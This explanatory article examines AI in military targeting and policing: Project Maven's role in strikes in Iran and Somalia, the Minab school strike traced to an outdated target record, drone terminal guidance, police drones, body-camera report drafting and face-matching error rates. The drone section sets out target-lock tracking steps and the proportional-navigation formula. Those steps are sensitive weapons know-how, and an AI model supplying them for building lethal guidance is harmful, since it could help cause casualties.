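Claude's place in the system is also in doubt. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven.

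In the first 24 hours of the war, from 28 February 2026, the United States struck over 1,000 targets and Israel struck over 750 more, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stanley credited Maven with helping to hit them, but these counts don't separate out the targets that software first detected.

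Probably few of the strikes on the first day of the American campaign against Iran began with a new detection. CSIS writes that American forces were working from a target list that Central Command had kept for years. A target database like this, the military's official record of possible targets, can supply a target without any new detection. Software may still have ranked the entries, updated their coordinates or matched them with weapons. But doing these steps faster doesn't help if an entry is out of date, which is the leading explanation for the missile strike that killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab that day. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the death toll, and Klare describes the outdated maps.

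After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thinks new targets probably came more slowly once the original list ran out, because staff have to identify and confirm each target and plan the attack. Even if a system produces a new list in minutes, confirming the targets on it takes longer.

It is therefore hard to tell how much of the tempo was due to Maven. The CSIS explainer calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, notes that Israel announced 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024. This shows that a military can strike more than 1,000 targets in a day without the Maven Smart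 System, especially with a list prepared in advance. It doesn't show that a military can do so without AI, because Israel had its own targeting software.

### Drones that steer themselves in the last seconds

A typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches its camera feed and steers by radio. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and jammers near the target interfere with it. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from a truck still has about 11 seconds to fly. A truck moving at 36 kilometres per hour covers nearly 110 metres in that time.

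Target lock allows the drone to keep following the truck. A simple version works like this:

1. The pilot puts a box around the truck on the screen, and the software stores the pixels inside it as a pattern.
2. In each new frame, the software searches near the box's last position for the patch that matches the pattern best, and moves the box there.
3. It converts the distance between the box and the centre of the picture into an angle.
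4. It turns the drone to bring it onto a collision course.
5. It updates the stored pattern, because the truck looks larger as the drone gets closer.

The angle depends on the lens:

angle = arctan (offset in pixels ÷ focal length in pixels)

A camera whose picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees has a focal length of 320 pixels. If the truck is 32 pixels to the right of centre, it is about 5.7 degrees to the right of the drone's nose.

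Steering straight at a moving truck tends to leave the drone chasing it from behind. Guided missiles commonly use a better rule, called proportional navigation:

turn rate = *N* × rate at which the direction to the target changes

*N* is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the truck stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide and the drone doesn't need to turn. If the direction drifts by 2 degrees a second and *N* is 3, the drone turns at 6 degrees a second until the drift stops.

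Only the pilot has judged what the object is. The software follows a pattern of pixels and does not need to recognise a truck, so it would follow an ambulance or a haystack in the same way.

The lock is also least reliable at long range, when the pilot most needs it. With the camera above, a truck 3 metres wide covers about 3 pixels at 300 metres, 10 pixels at 100 metres and 32 pixels at 30 metres. A pattern 3 pixels wide resembles many other things, so the box can slide onto a bush. Once the software has updated its pattern a few times, it will follow the bush just as steadily. A sharper camera or a narrower lens helps. A pilot with a working link would see the box slip and could correct it. After the link fails, nobody can, and the only record of what happened may be video from another drone overhead.

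A human therefore takes part in choosing the target but not in the final approach. This division predates the war in Ukraine. The American Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since the 1990s, also follows a target that the soldier locks onto before firing. A similar function is now cheap enough for armies to put on drones that they use up in very large numbers.

Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot can still watch until impact and steer the drone away if a civilian appears. However, the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag.

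Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and reduced the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Crews decide when to use the guidance, so part of the improvement may come from easier targets or better equipment. A hit means only that the drone reached the object the pilot locked onto. If the pilot mistook a farmer's van for an army van, better guidance makes the farmer more likely to die.

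Bondar found that people in Ukraine still chose the targets and that fully autonomous combat was still a goal. A drone that selects its own target needs a detector as well as a tracker, so the problems with false alarms and unfamiliar terrain discussed earlier apply to it too. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined the drone's computer, but the hardware is weak evidence of how well this function works or how often Russian crews use it.

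### Combat video as training data and as proof

Models trained in Afghanistan did badly in the Philippines, so footage from the battlefield where a model will be used is valuable. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. A thousand people working full time would need about a year to watch it all. Most of it presumably shows empty fields and roads, and people still have to label the vehicles and soldiers in the rest.

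Ukrainian units also use video to earn equipment. They upload footage of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units exchange the points for drones and other gear in an online shop. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August. Officials had doubled the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, and credited the participating units with 18,000 Russians killed or wounded in September.

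The scheme helps oversight because crews earn nothing for a claim without video, and someone outside the unit looks at the footage. It also sends equipment to crews with proven results. A drone that loses its link before impact can't transmit video of the hit, so crews have a reason to keep a second camera on the target.

Crews choose which videos to submit, and a crew that has hit a civilian car gains nothing by uploading the video. Reviewers who see only submitted strikes can reject false claims, but they can't estimate how often crews attack the wrong people. If developers then train software on those clips, they will be using mostly attacks that officials approved, with few examples of the mistakes the software should avoid. When officials double the points for infantry, they also give crews a reason to spend more time hunting individual soldiers, who are harder than tanks to tell from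 civilians in a drone's picture.

### Whether Maven makes strikes more accurate

Supporters argue that better detection saves lives. Software can search the whole frame at once, doesn't get tired, and may notice a civilian whom a busy crew has missed, as it did with the shepherd in the earlier test. NGA says it has worked to make Maven's models match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Maven was not used in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. One member of the Maven team wrote afterward that the civilians would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the project. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

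These arguments are about what might have happened. Kraus quotes a Google engineer who complained that people who promise that lives will be saved "don't really specify how". Manson told NPR (2026) that sources had assured her the military could control Maven's errors fairly well. She said this claim needs continual testing.

Civilian deaths can rise even when software makes strikes more accurate. If it cuts civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but doubles the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. An evaluation therefore has to measure both deaths per strike and the number of strikes.

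Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, tried this for Somalia. Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017, and Airwars has kept records of alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the study's counts, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

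| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. A few very deadly strikes could produce a difference of 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about 14% to a little over 20%, could also be due to chance, because there were so few strikes in the first period.

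The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

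The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the date Maven arrived is a poor substitute for that information. Its first users in Somalia soon dropped it, so probably some, and perhaps many, of the strikes after that date had no help from it. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large enough sample.

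The death counts are in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians were killed or wounded. Airwars' minimum is probably closer to the truth than the command's two, but local reports may become more complete over time, which would make later years look worse.

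A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Failing that, researchers could look at a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven wasn't introduced. The Somali figures can't show whether Maven caused the extra deaths or kept deaths from rising further. They also don't support the case for Maven, since any benefit was too small to lower either deaths or deaths per strike.

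The early models may have been poor. The study cites Manson's finding that their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was at times below 10%, though it doesn't tie that figure to Somalia. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article, Maven's integration lead calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. That may have made it an easier place to try unfinished software, with Somalis bearing the risk.

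### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat home in a van after a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The cousins died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

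The military rejected Barakat's claim that the attack had harmed civilians. In a June 2020 assessment described by NPR (2023), it concluded that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded warning fire. Troops had fired two volleys near the village at the start of the operation to keep people indoors. Barakat said that he and his friends saw no warning, and NPR's analysis found that the shots gave little warning. The military also took secondary explosions from the van to mean that there were weapons on board, a reading that Common Dreams calls untrue. NPR (2020) found no evidence in the military's account that the men were fighters or intended to threaten the troops.

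If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a van that people had overlooked. The disputed judgement was that the men inside were a threat, which nobody can determine from a box drawn around a vehicle. Somebody might have noticed the van a few seconds later anyway, so the cousins might have died even without Maven. But people who argue for such tools often assume that seeing more will make an attack more careful, whereas at Barisha the detection gave the commander another vehicle to attack.

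Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting and pressure from members of Congress. It told NPR that the review would make a "final determination" on whether the three men were civilians. It has never released the results.

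## The Minab school strike and the outdated record behind it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once shared a compound with it. A fence had separated the two for about ten years, but the official US target database still listed a military site there. Because the database was already wrong, the attack could happen without any detector misreading an image.

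Most public information about the American side comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters. The officials largely agree about the outdated record, but not about how much the use of software contributed to the strike.

### The attack and the death toll

The most detailed outside account comes from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. According to a summary by the activist outlet YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), the attack came between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. on a school day. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the floor above, after children had gone upstairs. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States fires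 in this war.

The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". It ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press (AP) report published by Gulf News. That finding is compatible with a mistake by the US military, since planners can hit the building they aimed at and still be wrong about who is inside. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected its findings.

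The death toll is uncertain, partly because news reports have relayed the same Iranian figure differently. Iranian authorities put the total at 168, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). CNN took that number to mean children only. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives 168 children and 14 adults, which matches the total of 182 in an earlier CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

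The figure of 182 is probably too high, because the detailed counts include far fewer children. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, though its figures of 66 boys and 54 girls total 120. Four days later the authorities published pictures of 119 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The best available figure is probably 157, which the UN mission also gives. It came more than six months after the attack and differs from the prosecutor's count by only one.

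### What the images showed, and where the note went

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A 2016 image shows a fence between the two sites, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls cut off another building in the complex, now a medical clinic. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that CNN also described a December 2025 image in which several people seem to be playing in the school's yard.

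The Public's Radio reported that satellite images suggest munitions also hit the clinic. This would be consistent with planners treating the old compound as a single site, but it doesn't prove that they did.

An analyst with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the change. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a solid wall 2 metres high casts a shadow about 3.5 metres long. At half a metre per pixel, that shadow would appear as a dark line up to seven pixels wide across the compound. The children, at about a pixel each, would have been harder to recognise, and a viewer might have needed the play area or a map to tell pupils from recruits. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN mission considered the school "clearly identifiable". The school could also be found without an image, since it appeared in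 Iranian business listings (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

In 2019 an analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated the entry. More reviews would have made little difference at this stage, because an analyst had already recorded the change. Someone still had to copy the note into the database, and no published account identifies anyone whose job that was.

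The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated target data was a problem before the war with Iran. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

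The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery for Minab. If so, the image dated from about 2019, when the fence, separate entrance and play area were already visible, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a reviewer checked only that the buildings were still standing, misread the yard, or never questioned a label from before the fence went up. Central Command officers created the target coordinates with outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both databases, according to The New York Times (2026). That best fits the old label, since a label can stay wrong even when newer images are available.

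### The checks before the strike

The old record carried a warning, but three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. The alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead.

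According to 袁's account of the CNN report, Pentagon leaders were pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, so analysts began with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. When the war began, many lower-tier entries, including the school's, still had old information, in some cases a decade old.

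This order of work was reasonable for tracking location, because a launcher can move within an hour and a naval base can't. But a building's use can change too. If most Iranian entries carried a warning, commanders could tell from it only that the data was old, not that this site had become a school. The rule to update first was also only advice in practice, since commanders could approve a target without resolving the alert.

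Checking a recent image of each target would have been manageable. Assuming 15 minutes per target, the roughly 1,000 targets the United States struck on the first day would have taken 250 hours, so about 30 analysts could have finished in one long working day. Proper vetting takes longer, and planners must have considered more targets than they struck that day. But most of the fixed sites had been on the list for years, so staff could have started checking them well before the war.

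It is less clear whether anyone was required to check the intelligence. American doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military objects from civilian ones, but target vetting, the formal process for checking the underlying intelligence, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether that review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

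In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti, people normally check the targets once more to confirm that they are legitimate. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a further review in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. At Minab, the anomaly was a change between old and new images, so a reviewer who saw only the current image and the label "IRGC" had little reason to request the comparison that would have revealed it. Nobody has said publicly whether a reviewer requested one.

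After that, there was little chance of catching the mistake, because a Tomahawk has no crew who might have seen children in the yard.

### The unpublished inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, a US official told the AP (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which three sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official disagreed, saying an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and the two could not run at the same time.

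That investigation's findings went to Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers are allowed to see what the service members involved told investigators, even though those accounts could help commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. If other entries have the same fault, this secrecy makes it harder for staff outside that group to find them.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It does not seem to have published any findings by early December. The closest thing to an official admission came in May, when Admiral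 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

### Human error, speed or too much trust in Maven

People first suspected AI, largely because the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over its Claude model. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the base had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, whereas current AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. They thought software would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can compare many more images and documents than a person.

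Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, also blames people and institutions. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a "moribund" career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill such posts.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) also holds the decision process responsible, but gives software a larger role in the danger. Crootof, a law professor, argues that a system working from bad data produces bad results at "unprecedented speed and scale". On this view, an outdated label that might once have sat unused in a file can now reach an officer within minutes, along with hundreds of other labels, but the people checking them work no faster than before.

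Bloomberg's September account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), was the most critical of how people used Maven. It relied on people involved in the military's internal review. According to the account, military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

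All these accounts are compatible on how the error began: people recorded a military site and failed to correct the record. They conflict over what happened next. Albergotti's article treats blaming AI as a mistake, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, the software did pass the error on as a recommendation. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the review, while much of Albergotti's evidence is about how targeting normally works. But Bloomberg's sources are also anonymous, and the review is still secret.

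The CNN and Bloomberg accounts conflict in a less obvious way. An officer who passes over a warning about old data knowingly accepts a risk, whereas one who trusts Maven too much may not realise there is one. Clearer information about the data would help the second officer but not the first. Both could have happened, with senior commanders waiving the warnings and staff below them assuming that a recommended target was sound, but the published accounts don't show who saw which information.

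Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But a person can approve a target without seeing a current image of it. If Maven's recommendation relied on the same old record, an officer who took it as confirmation counted the same source twice.

The missiles would quite possibly have hit the school even without Maven, because the entry was years old and commanders were in a hurry. Maven made a difference if slower list-building would have left time for somebody to check the entry, or if officers took its recommendation as a sign that somebody already had. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. That could be true of Minab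 too, since a program that ranks the entries it receives can work as programmed and still recommend a school when the entry is outdated.

### The missing civilian-protection staff

Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Pentagon had built up this workforce after adopting an action plan in 2022. Crootof counts about 166 people and says the department eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on ProPublica, gives the number as 200 and describes a mission that now exists mostly on paper. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and the command restored only a handful of posts for the war in Iran.

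At 15 minutes per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks. A full team could therefore have checked the first day's list in time, if it had received the list and had the authority to remove entries. It might still have missed the school if it relied on the same database, but such a team's job is to catch outdated and mistaken identities. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

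The cuts are compatible with the other explanations because they removed people who might have questioned an old label, whether those people saw it in Maven or on a printed list.

### What has changed since

The military has reportedly changed parts of the process so that Maven flags inconsistencies and staff use more open-source information and refresh planned targets before a strike. Refreshing targets is the change most likely to have saved the school, provided that someone compares a recent image with the label, because the picture from December 2025 already existed.

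Open-source information would probably have helped too, given the business listings. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. But public maps have gaps, so if a map shows no school, that isn't good evidence that there is none. An opponent could also label a barracks as a school, which is a good reason to have a person review the mismatch instead of letting software delete the target.

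The new flags are harder to judge, because commanders already had warnings in February and went ahead. Another flag will help if it is specific ("a public map shows a school here") and if the strike can't proceed until a named person has answered it. There is no public evidence that either condition is met.

Maven also still can't correct the official database, MIDB. If it flags a building and an officer drops that building from the day's list, the wrong entry stays in MIDB until somebody changes it by hand, and the next planner can select the building again. The analyst's 2019 note failed in much the same way, with the right information in one system and the wrong label in another.

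## How police software reads video from drones and body cameras

Police can lose a correction much as the US military lost the analyst's note about Minab. On 20 October 2025, armed officers handcuffed teenagers outside a Maryland high school because of an alert that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The alert came from software that searches video from fixed school cameras for guns. Police also use software to analyse video from body cameras and from the drones they send to emergency calls, though companies advertise more functions than police forces use.

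| Function | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automatic drone flight to a call, with live video | In service |
| Licence-plate reading from a drone | Advertised; extent of use unclear |
| Live body-camera video to a control room | In service |
| Automatic tagging and search of body-camera video | Offered; at least one sheriff's office has funding for it |
| Translation through a body camera | On trial in Winnipeg |
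| Report drafts from recorded speech | In use in parts of the US; on trial in Canada |
| Face matching after an event | In service |
| Live face matching from vans | In service in London; on trial in Western Australia |
| Live face matching on body cameras | Tested in Edmonton, without alerts to officers |

### A drone sent to an emergency call

A typical flight starts when a call-taker enters an address and a type of incident into the dispatch system. Software converts the address to coordinates and flies the drone there from a rooftop dock. A pilot at a police station can take over at any time, so a human is on the loop for the flight. When the drone arrives, the pilot points the camera and looks for whoever the caller described, while officers on the way watch the video on a phone or a screen in the car.

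How much they can make out depends on the lens. With the drone camera from the earlier example (4-micrometre detectors and a 100-millimetre lens), each pixel covers 6 millimetres at a distance of 150 metres, so a 20-centimetre pistol spans about 33 pixels. With a 25-millimetre lens, the pistol spans about 8 pixels and a phone about 6. A viewer who has just heard "man with a gun" could easily mistake one for the other.

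To read a licence plate, software finds the plate in the picture, corrects for the slant, reads the characters and checks them against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. The drone has to view the car from an angle, because the plate is nearly invisible from directly above. If the software reads each of seven characters correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole plate right about 93% of the time. An officer can catch a misread character by looking at the picture, but police can stop the wrong car even when the software reads the plate correctly. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a family at gunpoint because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

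### From body-camera recording to police report

Until recently, officers uploaded video by docking their cameras after a shift. The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, describes cameras that now stream to a control room during an incident. Most recordings still go unwatched. The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, records thousands of hours of video a month, and the US Justice Department has awarded the county almost $1 million for software that flags arrests, pursuits, uses of force and medical calls. A supervisor could then type "step out of the vehicle" and jump to that moment.

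A search for those words presumably relies on a transcript, so it would miss an officer who pulled a driver out without speaking. The supervisor would find that scene only if the software had tagged the struggle. But the recording still exists, so the office could check a random sample of untagged video for incidents the software missed.

Software can also blur faces and other private details before police release a video. Spokane's city police spend about 11 minutes of staff time on each minute of footage, at a cost of $8.36, or about $500 per hour of video. In Winnipeg, 40 officers began a six-month body-camera trial in June 2026, and the force added an AI translator in August, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *AI translator coming to Winnipeg police body cams* (2026). When the officer presses a button, the camera recognises which of more than 50 languages the other person is speaking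 and translates it into English. Both people may miss a mistranslation during the conversation, but a human translator could find it later in the recording.

Software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings affects more cases. Axon, the main American supplier of body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that transcribes the sound from a recording and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer then corrects and signs it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police are testing the program in Alberta and British Columbia on cases ranging from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not on murder or other major crimes, according to *This is herculean* (Baig, 2026). Because the program works from sound, its draft would leave out, for example, a suspect silently dropping a bag, unless the officer mentioned it.

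Techdirt, a technology blog critical of such tools, describes a Utah police report in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. Any officer would notice and delete that error, but could more easily miss a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker, especially after signing many other reports that day.

The best evidence so far suggests that Draft One saves much less than the 25% of an officer's time that Axon's chief executive thinks it could free up. R Street describes a 2024 randomised trial by criminologists at the University of South Carolina, in which officers saved no time overall because checking the drafts took up the time they saved on writing. In a follow-up in May 2026, the same team found that AI-assisted reports scored lower on accuracy and usefulness to investigators. Newer language models may do better, but the trial is stronger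 evidence than Axon's forecast because it had a comparison group. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, doesn't accept reports written with AI.

### How software matches a face

Face matching turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are:

1. A detector finds a face in the frame and marks the eyes, nose and mouth.
2. The software rotates and scales the face so that these points always fall in the same places.
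3. A neural network turns the result into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Its developers have trained it on many photographs of the same people, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give different ones.
4. The software compares this list with the stored list for every person on a watchlist.
5. If the best match scores above a threshold, the software raises an alert.

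A common measure of similarity multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂

The software scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which gives two identical lists a score of 1. If each face had only three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. At a threshold of 0.9, only the first pair would produce an alert. Companies often convert similarity to their own scales, so a score of 0.6 may represent quite different degrees of similarity in different products.

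Each name added to the watchlist increases the chance that the software will falsely match an innocent passer-by. If one comparison produces a false match with probability *f*, and the list has *N* names, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is about *N* × *f*. For *M* passers-by, the expected number of false alerts is about *M* × *N* × *f*.

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) of Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the accuracy of facial recognition software for the London and South Wales police. With 10,000 names on the watchlist and a match threshold of 0.6, the software falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 and found 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. With 7,000 names, the false-match rate would be about one in 8,500. The table applies these figures to a city where one face in 10,000 belongs to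 someone on the list.

| Faces scanned in a day | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| 100,000 | about 12 | about 9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 118 | about 89 |

Scanning more faces increases the number of innocent people whom police might stop, but about 43% of alerts are right in every row. That share depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list. If officers scanned only people at incidents where one in 500 was on the list, about 94% of alerts would be right. The calculation assumes that everyone who isn't on the list is equally likely to set off a false alert, but a man who looks like someone on the list may set one off every time he walks past a camera.

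### Error rates by group and image quality

A 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the error rates of 189 face recognition algorithms across demographic groups. Many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though the most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps. The algorithms are now old, so this range is a poor guide to any product on sale in 2026, but it is a good reason to ask for each product's error rates by group.

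In December 2025, the Guardian reported on the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software that British police use to search custody photographs. At a low threshold, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

Police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce this gap, but lowered it again after forces complained of losing leads. At the higher setting, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost leads may have been false, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the higher setting harmed investigations.

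London's Metropolitan Police uses a stricter threshold than 0.6 for live matching. In the year to September 2025, it counted 10 false alerts among about 3.1 million scanned faces, a far lower rate than in the worked example. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to compare error rates between racial groups precisely, and a comparison would also require knowing how many of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. The count also excludes wanted people the cameras missed.

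Body cameras give poorer images than a camera on a van. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 140 degrees evenly, a face 16 centimetres wide spans about 42 pixels at 3 metres but only 13 at 10 metres. The officer's movement also blurs the image, and a camera on the chest often sees faces from below. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all facial recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*).

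### The Edmonton trial

Axon stopped work on face matching for its products in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board, but returned to it in Edmonton, Canada, on 3 December 2025. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a trial with up to 50 officers, planned for the rest of that month. The watchlists held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and 724 with warrants for serious crimes. The software ran only while a camera was actively recording. It used a "silent mode" that sent officers no alerts, and specially trained colleagues checked possible matches later.

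Silent mode protected people from being stopped because of a false match. But it also prevented the trial from showing whether alerts make officers safer, which was the main justification for the trial. Counting misses as well as false matches would require finding people from the watchlist whom the software had failed to recognise. Putting volunteers on a test list, as in the British study, would have made that easier.

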